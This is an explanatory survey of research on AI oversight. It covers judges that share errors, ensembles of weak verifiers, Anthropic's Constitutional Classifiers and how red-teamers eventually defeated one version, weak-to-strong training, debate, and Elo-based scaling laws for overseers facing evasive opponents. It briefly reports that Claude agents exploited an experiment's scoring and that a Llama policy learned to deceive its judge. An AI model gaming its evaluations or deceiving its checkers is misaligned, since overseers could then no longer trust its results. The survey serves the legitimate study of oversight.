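Accurate models agree often even when their mistakes have nothing in common. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

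$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average chance that the two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, calculated from the probabilities they give each option. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and each question has $n$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}.$$

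The last term is the chance that independent models pick the same wrong option. If both averages are 0.8 and there are four options, chance agreement is $0.64 + 0.04/3 \approx 0.65$. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.28. A $\kappa$ of zero means they agree no more often than independent models would. An older measure counted any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that always chose different wrong options looked identical.

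Goel and colleagues used the measure to test whether judges favor models that make mistakes similar to their own. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam in 14 subjects. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model's mistakes were to each judge's. The models also answered in free text, and nine general judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters marked those answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

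Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects real quality, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were mostly weaker for larger judges. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% versus 51%).

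This bias can arise even when a judge does not favor a familiar style. A judge without a reference answer relies on its own knowledge, so it will probably accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Using a judge from a different developer is only a partial remedy, because Goel and colleagues found the bias between model families as well as within them.

Models' mistakes also overlap more as the models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, both on MMLU-Pro and on a set of reasoning tasks, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, the general judges most capable of checking a frontier model will also be the most likely to share its mistakes. The data are multiple-choice answers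 from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the overlap among today's frontier models could be larger or smaller.

None of the nine judges was a specialized verifier. Being trained to judge might lead specialized verifiers to make different mistakes, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that most of the leading open reward models share a starting model or very similar training data.

Comparing judges' verdicts isn't enough to show whether they make different mistakes. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three general judges from different developers scored 640 test runs for harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the runs very similarly, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. MiniMax M2.5 agreed less with either (0.60 to 0.73). Without known answers, a high correlation could mean that both judges are right or that they share the same mistakes. Agreement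 also depended on the question, with correlations ranging from −0.04 to 0.68 when the judges scored how realistic the test scenarios were.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

If two models make different mistakes, one model's surprise at the other's answer can reveal an error. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this with general models of up to 8 billion parameters that had no training to judge. One model answers a question, and another reads the answer in a single pass without writing anything. The reader's surprise at an answer of $T$ tokens is

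$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reader gives each token. Asked when the United States entered the Second World War, Llama 3 8B answered 1942 instead of 1941, and Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer a low probability. For an answer of one token, a probability of 2% means a surprise of 50, while a probability of 90% means a surprise of 1.1.

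On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty and 0.5 for guessing. OLMo 7B's own uncertainty detected its errors no better than guessing (0.50), but the surprise of Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the same size from another family, had an AUROC of 0.90. The same checker had a lower AUROC, 0.84, on answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much weaker model in its own family.

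Across all pairs on MMLU, how well the checker caught mistakes barely depended on how much more accurate it was than the answering model (a correlation of 0.12). Gorbett and Jana conclude that a checker from a different family can work as well as a much stronger one on such questions. The accuracy gap mattered more on TriviaQA (0.63), where models must recall facts without a list of options, perhaps because a checker of similar ability doesn't know the fact either. TriviaQA pairs with a large gap had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small one.

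Models of the same size can differ in capability, which limits what we can conclude from the MMLU result. Qwen2.5-7B answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo 7B only 56%. In every pair Gorbett and Jana tested, the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the results don't show whether a less capable checker would help.

How the checker is used also makes a large difference. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the checker was more accurate by over five points. TriviaQA here includes a source text, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

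| | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the checker if the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Measure the checker's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Have the checker answer, then compare | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

These small models' verdicts were hardly better than guessing on MMLU and TriviaQA, even though the probabilities they assigned to the answers were informative. In maths, having the checker write its own solution worked far better than either quick method but takes much more computing.

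### Weighting many weak verifiers

Asking one judge repeatedly works less well than asking different judges, because one judge's votes often repeat the same mistake. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative reward model described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), was right 59.8% of the time on questions with objectively correct answers. A vote among 32 of its verdicts raised its accuracy only to 60.4%.

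Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 different checkers in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. The checkers, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters, included both reward models and general models prompted to act as judges. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and their method, Weaver, used the checkers' scores to pick one.

A plain average of the scores works badly because some checkers are much worse than others; their success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points. A weighted average beat the plain one by up to 11.2 points when the researchers fitted the weights using the correct answers to every question. Weights fitted to labels for only 1% of the questions did far worse.

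Weaver avoids this need for labels by estimating each checker's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. It turns the scores into yes-or-no votes, drops low-quality checkers and assumes the rest make independent mistakes. It still uses labels for 1% of the questions, sometimes as few as five, to estimate what share of all the answers are correct.

A simplified case with three checkers shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Let checker $i$ be right with probability $a_i$, whether the answer is correct or not, and let $e_i = 2a_i - 1$. Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

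$$A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j), \qquad \text{which means} \qquad 2A_{ij} - 1 = e_i e_j.$$

Multiplying two of these products and dividing by the third leaves one unknown:

$$e_1^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

If $A_{12}$, $A_{13}$ and $A_{23}$ are 74%, 66% and 62%, then $e_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$ and $a_1 = 0.9$. The same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two checkers. This requires no labels, provided the checkers do better than guessing.

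These accuracies then set the weight of each vote. Suppose the 90% checker accepts an answer and the other two reject it. Starting from even odds, the odds that the answer is correct are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.96.$$

The accurate checker's vote almost cancels out the other two.

This calculation can be badly wrong when checkers make the same mistakes. If a copy of the 80% checker replaces the 70% one, the two copies always agree, so the formula rates each of them 100% accurate and the 90% checker only 74%. Weaver's checkers are not copies, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional one helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

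Weaver nevertheless did very well. The table gives the percentage of questions with a correct final choice.

| | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, first answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2 | 49.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 72.7 |
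| Plain average of ten top reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| o3-mini, first answer | 94.4 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| Perfect choice among 100 answers | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver closed 82% of the gap between taking the first answer and choosing perfectly. It also slightly outscored o3-mini, OpenAI's early-2025 reasoning model, although o3-mini gave one answer per question while Weaver used 100 answers and 33 checkers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and checkers no larger than that, Weaver averaged 70.0%, close to the 71.6% from a majority vote over the 70-billion-parameter model's answers.

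Only part of Weaver's gain came from combining checkers. It beat RewardBench's top-ranked reward model by an average of 15 points. In a separate test, where the researchers used the correct answers to identify the best single checker, adding more checkers improved on it by at most 8.5 points. Much of Weaver's advantage therefore seems to come from finding out which checkers suit a given test, which their benchmark rankings did not predict.

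Running 33 checkers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy (98.2% by another figure in the paper) and cut the compute used for checking by 99.97%. Including the compute used to generate the 100 answers, the saving was 97.3%. The small model was trained on 80% of the questions in a dataset and tested on the other 20%, so the result shows that it can replace the ensemble on familiar kinds of question. It is little evidence of how the small model would perform on new subjects or against a policy trained to exploit it.

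### Calling a strong judge only when necessary

Combining two checkers takes less compute if the large one runs only where the small one is uncertain. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, paired a small reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a large general reasoning model. They trained the reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama on only 6,766 preference pairs.

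An ordinary scalar reward model is a poor starting point, because Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary zero point for each prompt. Several copies of such a model might give an answer very different scores and still agree about which answer is better. Xu and colleagues therefore had their model read both answers and output one number for the difference in quality. It also estimates how unfamiliar the pair is:

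$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers representing the pair, $\lambda$ is a constant, and the matrix $\Sigma$ makes $u$ grow when the pair differs from the training data. The model divides its raw score by $u$. For a raw score of 2, the chance that the first answer is better is 88% when $u = 1$ and 81% when $u = 1.4$.

The router sends a pair to DeepSeek-R1 when $u$ exceeds a threshold. It does not use the other kind of uncertainty, which arises when two answers are about equally good, because a stronger judge would be unlikely to help there. The table compares this rule with sending the same number of pairs at random. All figures are percentages.

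| Share sent, RewardBench | Accuracy | Accuracy, random pairs | Share sent, RM-Bench | Accuracy | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3 | | 0 | 68.0 | |
| 1.9 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 2.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 9.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 10.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 24.1 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 26.7 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 42.5 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 44.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| 100 | 92.3 | | 100 | 88.1 | |

On the first RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 86% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1 could provide. On RM-Bench, where the reward model was wrong about a third of the time, sending 44.1% of pairs achieved only 69%. The reward model's uncertainty helped identify its mistakes, but many occurred on familiar-looking pairs, where uncertainty was low.

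The two checkers made partly different mistakes. On RewardBench's chat questions, the reward model alone scored 95.8% and DeepSeek-R1 alone 95.5%, while the combination scored 98.3%. But safety accuracy rose only from 89.4% to 90.0% when the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about, 42.5% of the total, went to DeepSeek-R1. Sending random pairs instead raised it to 91.6%, apparently because the reward model's safety errors were concentrated where its uncertainty was low. On RM-Bench's safety questions, however, selecting pairs by uncertainty worked slightly better than selecting them at random.

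In training, the benefits were small. An 8-billion-parameter policy won 28.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard after training with the reward model alone, and 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the least familiar 18.3% of pairs. Sending random pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 28.5%. Differences this small may be noise, because sending 6.4% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, which is worse than using the reward model alone.

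### What does the extra judging cost?

According to Xu and colleagues, a scalar reward model uses about as much computation per verdict as a language model uses to write one token, while a reasoning judge often writes more than 1,000 tokens. Their reward model took 518 seconds to process the 11,943 pairs in RM-Bench, and the run that sent every pair to DeepSeek-R1 took 5,642 seconds. These times are only a rough measure of computation because they also depend on the hardware and on a limit of 200 requests a minute for DeepSeek-R1.

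If a reward model costs 1 unit per verdict, a judge costs 100, and the router sends 10% of cases to the judge, the average cost is $1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 11$ units per case. That is 11% of the cost of sending every case to the judge. Ten of the 11 units go to the judge, so a cheaper reward model could save at most 1 unit, and a better uncertainty estimate that let the router call the judge less often would save much more.

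A more expensive checker does not always judge better. Wang and colleagues trained a fast scalar reward model and a much slower generative one on the same data. The generative model scored higher on RM-Bench (86.2% to 83.6%) and JudgeBench (81.4% to 76.3%), which mostly test correctness. On a test of specific qualities such as clarity and avoiding repetition, it scored 83.8%, while the scalar model scored 91.6%. They suggest that reasoning models like the generative one focus too much on correctness. The two models also differ in size and starting model, so reasoning may not be the only cause, but the results suggest that the two kinds of checker have different strengths.

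### The policy as its own judge

Some leading developers have moved away from separate reward models in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using simple rules and test cases wherever they can verify an answer. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a generative reward model and grades answers against rubrics (written criteria for a task). Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's answers and its judging. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring robust and requires few human labels.

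The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an earlier use of voting, in which DeepSeek-V3's own votes served as feedback on open-ended questions. Six votes raised the model's score on the first RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%, a larger gain than DeepSeek-GRM-27B got from 32 votes on a different test.

Agnihotri and Kapoor describe a similar approach in the Kimi models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers against rubrics. For Kimi K3, a judge that works as an agent writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that none of these developers reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

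A policy that judges itself can follow its own answers, even as training changes them. But it has almost no independence. An error in what the policy has learned probably affects its judgments too, and the findings of Goel and colleagues suggest that it will reward the resulting mistake. Rubrics may help by pointing the policy to things it would otherwise miss, but only if they cover the mistake. Judging this way also takes a lot of compute, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active at a time.

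Separate small judges are still used. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes training Compass Thinker, a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter generative reward model. When a reference answer exists, the small judge gives a reward of 1 if the policy's output is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse.

### Classifiers that screen a frontier model

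Anthropic uses dedicated classifiers to screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains these Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In the original version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked Claude's answer.

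According to *Exstill* (2026), a review of such systems, the original classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, about one conversation in 260, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

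In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system that uses far less compute. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads Claude's answer together with the request, then added stages that need less compute in front of it. Anthropic doesn't publish the classifiers' parameter counts, but the paper identifies some of the models they are built on. In the table, a cost of 1 is the compute used by the single classifier.

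| | What does the screening | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | A classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 for requests and a smaller one for answers | about 0.67 |
| Single classifier | A classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1 |
| Two stages | A small classifier, then one about three times its size, built from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 |
| Final system | A linear probe, then a probe and a classifier together | less than 0.025 |

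In the two-stage system, the small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one. If the larger one costs 1 unit per conversation and the small one a third of a unit, the average cost is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. In the earlier example, by contrast, the strong judge accounted for nearly all the cost. Newer models and more efficient software also produced some of the saving in the table.

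The small classifier can be fairly inaccurate as long as it rarely misses a harmful conversation. Its false alarms lead only to a further check, because the system refuses a request only if the larger classifier flags it too. But a harmful conversation that the small classifier misses never reaches the larger one, so Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their harmful test examples.

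The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations. Claude has already computed these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and external classifiers pick up partly different signals and that combining them can work better than either alone.

On real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of conversations. *Exstill* reports that the system adds about 1% in computing overhead. This fits the other figures, since increasing the original 23.7% overhead by half for the single classifier and then dividing by 40 gives 0.9%.

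The cheaper system also held up well against people Anthropic paid to defeat it. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that produced detailed answers to all eight test questions. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the original design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the single classifier, but that difference could easily be chance. Experts outside the paid program eventually defeated the two-stage version on all the questions, with substantial effort and automated tools.

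Screening for a fixed list of dangers is easier to do with little compute than monitoring what an agent does. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors its model Astra for signs of misalignment whenever customers use it with tools, and that OpenAI acknowledges this takes significant compute.

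## Can a weaker checker supervise a stronger system?

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Scalable oversight usually rests on the assumption that many tasks are like this. If checking an answer is easier than producing it, a weaker checker may be able to supervise a stronger system.

People often run together three claims based on this assumption:

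- A strong model can learn a task well from a weak model's labels.
- A weak judge can pick the better of two answers that strong models defend.
- A weak checker can catch a strong system that is trying to mislead it.

The last claim is the hardest to support because a system trying to get past its checker has an incentive to find the checker's flaws, unlike a student model learning from flawed labels.

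### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors and large models as stand-ins for future systems that people can't fully check. They trained a small model on correct labels for one task, then had it label new examples. A large pretrained model learned from those labels, mistakes included. To find out what the large model could have achieved, they also trained it on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the weak labels recovered:

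$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

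The student can beat its supervisor because pretraining may already have taught it most of what the task requires. The supervisor's labels then only have to show which task to do. In experiments with models from the GPT-4 family, students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
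| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

A reward model learns the last of these tasks, so weak labels were least effective at producing a strong checker. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of these reward models and did not train a policy against them.

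Better training methods recovered more of the gap on some tasks. One method rewards the student for its own confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another method trains a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labels its data. This helped in chess but not in predicting preferences.

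Students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes, although larger students copied fewer of them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may be a bigger problem when people are the supervisors, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and so may learn to reproduce human errors. The pretraining data also probably included material similar to many of the test tasks, but it may not include such material for skills that no human has.

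A later experiment recovered nearly the whole gap on a chat dataset. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the student had 4 billion parameters and the supervisor had 0.5 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. However, Anthropic says in a technical post that the agents exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not expected, and it warns of methods that overfit the measure. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production. The 0.97 is therefore good evidence that the gap can be recovered for one pair of models on one dataset, but not that the method works generally.

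In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the weak supervisor was usually a specialist, because it had been trained on correct labels for the task. People may not have such labels for tasks beyond their own abilities.

### Judging strong models' arguments

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use, where the user often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

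Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared both methods with having the judge answer alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the arguments, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The study used nine sets of two-choice questions, and the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. Whether it was better than no help depended on what the judge lacked. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except Gemma, the weakest. But every judge did better when it could read the article itself, so a judge that only lacks information should get it directly.

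In text tasks such as maths and science questions, the judge and debaters had the same information, so the judge's disadvantage was in skill. Results were weaker on these tasks, which are closer to the problem scalable oversight has to solve. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them.

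Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text tasks without an article, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge that always agreed with it would be right just as often without catching any errors. The real judges came close to this in consultancy, where the strong model convinced them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Training on their verdicts as rewards would reinforce the strong model's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught far more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

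None of the judges had been trained to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this put debate at a disadvantage, because ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly, and they suggest training judges on debates. They also prompted the debaters to argue rather than training them to win, whereas the theory behind debate concerns debaters trained to win. Prompted debaters may be easier to judge, particularly because their developers had already trained them to be honest.

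### People who expect the model to be right

Knowing that a model is usually right can make its errors harder for a human judge to catch. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always correct. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, which is also what a participant would have scored by accepting all of them.

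In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after the conversations, still lower than if they had accepted the model's direct answer to every question. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of the other participants, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. The odds they gave to the model's answer rose about threefold on average after the conversations, compared with about fivefold for the other participants.

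In the second study, 106 freelancers had more time and could search the web but not use other AI systems. Each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. That half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%.

The research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of an answer, even if its conclusion was wrong. Ten people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers. The group is too small to show that people do better without the model, but its average doesn't suggest that seeing the answers helped.

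Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants were less accurate when their conversations with the model lasted more than one exchange. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer otherwise. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it will probably become less useful as models improve.

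### Oversight as a contest

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. Up to 14 general models played both roles in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, an audit of code for hidden flaws, and a role-played scenario about containing an AI system. In debate, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the opponents.

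Each model received one Elo rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer 400 points behind has a 9% chance of winning.

The next step was to relate skill in a game to general capability. Engels and colleagues measured general capability $g$ by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They modeled its rating in the game as

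$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

A model with general capability below $g_1$ can't play the game usefully. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general capability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. Above $g_2$, more capability adds nothing, as in noughts and crosses between two perfect players. A simple counting game with a known best strategy showed all three stages. For the four oversight games, a statistical test determined how many stages the data supported.

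The slopes of the overseer's and opponent's separate curves show which side gains more as models improve. In debate and the role-played scenario, overseers became more skilled as general capability increased, while opponents stayed about the same. In Mafia, both improved, but overseers improved faster. In the code audit, opponents improved much more than overseers.

Recchia and colleagues question how encouraging the debate result is for oversight. The questions did not get harder as the models improved, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers. If so, the result would be weak evidence of how well they could judge a debate on a question they couldn't answer.

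### Chains of overseers

If the gap between overseer and opponent is too large to cross at once, a series of smaller steps may work better. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. With $n$ steps, the overall chance of success is

$$P(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the overseer's chance of winning at step $j$. More steps make each $p_j$ larger but add more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game from the fitted curves. The table gives the resulting chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability.

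| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Code audit | 10.0% |
| Role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is partly due to its rules. A judge that picks a side at random wins half its debates, so 51.7% is only slightly better than guessing. Random play almost never wins the other games.

The percentages are also extrapolations. Chatbot Arena ratings for the models in the study ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so no two models were 400 points apart. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the data and that failures at different steps are independent. If successive overseers share a weakness, a system that gets past one may also get past the next.

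### What specialization adds

All of these overseers were general models. In the same framework, a specialized verifier would have extra skill in one game at the same level of general capability. If training to judge adds $s$ points, the overseer's chance of winning becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E(g) - s)/400}}.$$

Suppose the opponent leads by 400 points in the game itself. With no specialized training, the overseer wins 9% of the time. Training that adds 200 points raises this to 24%, and training that adds 400 points raises it to 50%.

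Specialization can matter more in a chain because it helps at every step. Suppose that each point of general capability adds one point of skill for both sides, and that an overseer has an advantage of $s$ points over an opponent with the same general capability. For a total gap of $D$ points, the formula used by Engels and colleagues becomes

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - s)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

The table shows the results for an illustrative gap of 800 points.

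| Overseer's advantage $s$ | Success in one step | Success with the best chain | Steps in the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 200 | 3% | 7% | 3 |
| 400 | 9% | 33% | 4 |

Extra steps only add chances to fail when the overseers have no advantage, but with an advantage of 400 points, four steps are more than three times as likely to succeed as one. Every overseer in the chain needs that same advantage, though, so developers would have to train a new specialist at each step.

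### Is a fixed bonus realistic?

A trained verifier's advantage will probably shrink as the opponent improves. The judges that Singh and colleagues trained on weak models' answers lost accuracy on strong models' answers. In the Elo formula, this would reduce $s$ as the gap to the opponent grows.

The system being checked can specialize too, as the Llama policy in the Meta and Yale study did when it learned to deceive its judge. If training adds 200 points to both the verifier and the policy, the gap between them does not change. Developers who use a verifier as the training reward give the policy practice against that verifier.

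A win rate can also hide false alarms. In the code audit, the overseer wins by flagging a program that contains a hidden flaw, so an overseer that flagged every program would never lose. The results for OS-Shepherd-9B on OSReward's hard set show how misleading this could be. The share of failures caught rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, a gain of about 370 Elo points, but the share of successful runs accepted fell from 97.7% to 66.3%, a loss of about 530. The conversion to Elo is only illustrative, because the agents in OSReward were not trying to fool the judge. Still, a fair estimate of $s$ has to count both missed failures and false alarms.

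The bonus would also have to be very large to make oversight dependable. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with nuclear power, where US regulators require reactors to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. An overseer that lost only one game in 10,000 would need a 1,600-point lead over its opponent. Raising an overseer's chance of winning from 9% to 24% helps, but it would still lose about three games in four.

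### How many human labels can a weaker judge replace?

Developers also use judges to measure how good a new model is overall. If the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task, there is a mathematical limit on how much the judge can help.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by how often their answers match its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, so it repeats 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes and scores 95%. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it repeats only five of those mistakes and scores 85%, although it is more accurate than Model A.

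Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge always ranks models in reverse order of accuracy when the questions have two options and every model is right wherever the judge is. Even a judge that agrees with human labels 85% of the time can get the ranking seriously wrong, because it can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction, while leading models often differ by only a few points.

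A small set of human labels can correct the judge's bias. Let $s_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is truly good and 0 if it isn't, and let $\tilde{s}_i$ be the judge's verdict. People label $n$ answers, and the judge marks those and $N$ more. The estimate of the model's true score is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}\tilde{s}_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{s}_i\right).$$

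The first term is the ordinary average of the human labels. The part in brackets shows whether the judge rated the labeled sample as unusually good or bad. If the sample happened to contain easy questions, for example, this part lowers the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method using the same scores has a lower variance. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the correction makes each human label worth at most

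$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives good answers. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so $\tau$ is at most 2. The judge can save no more than half of the human labels.

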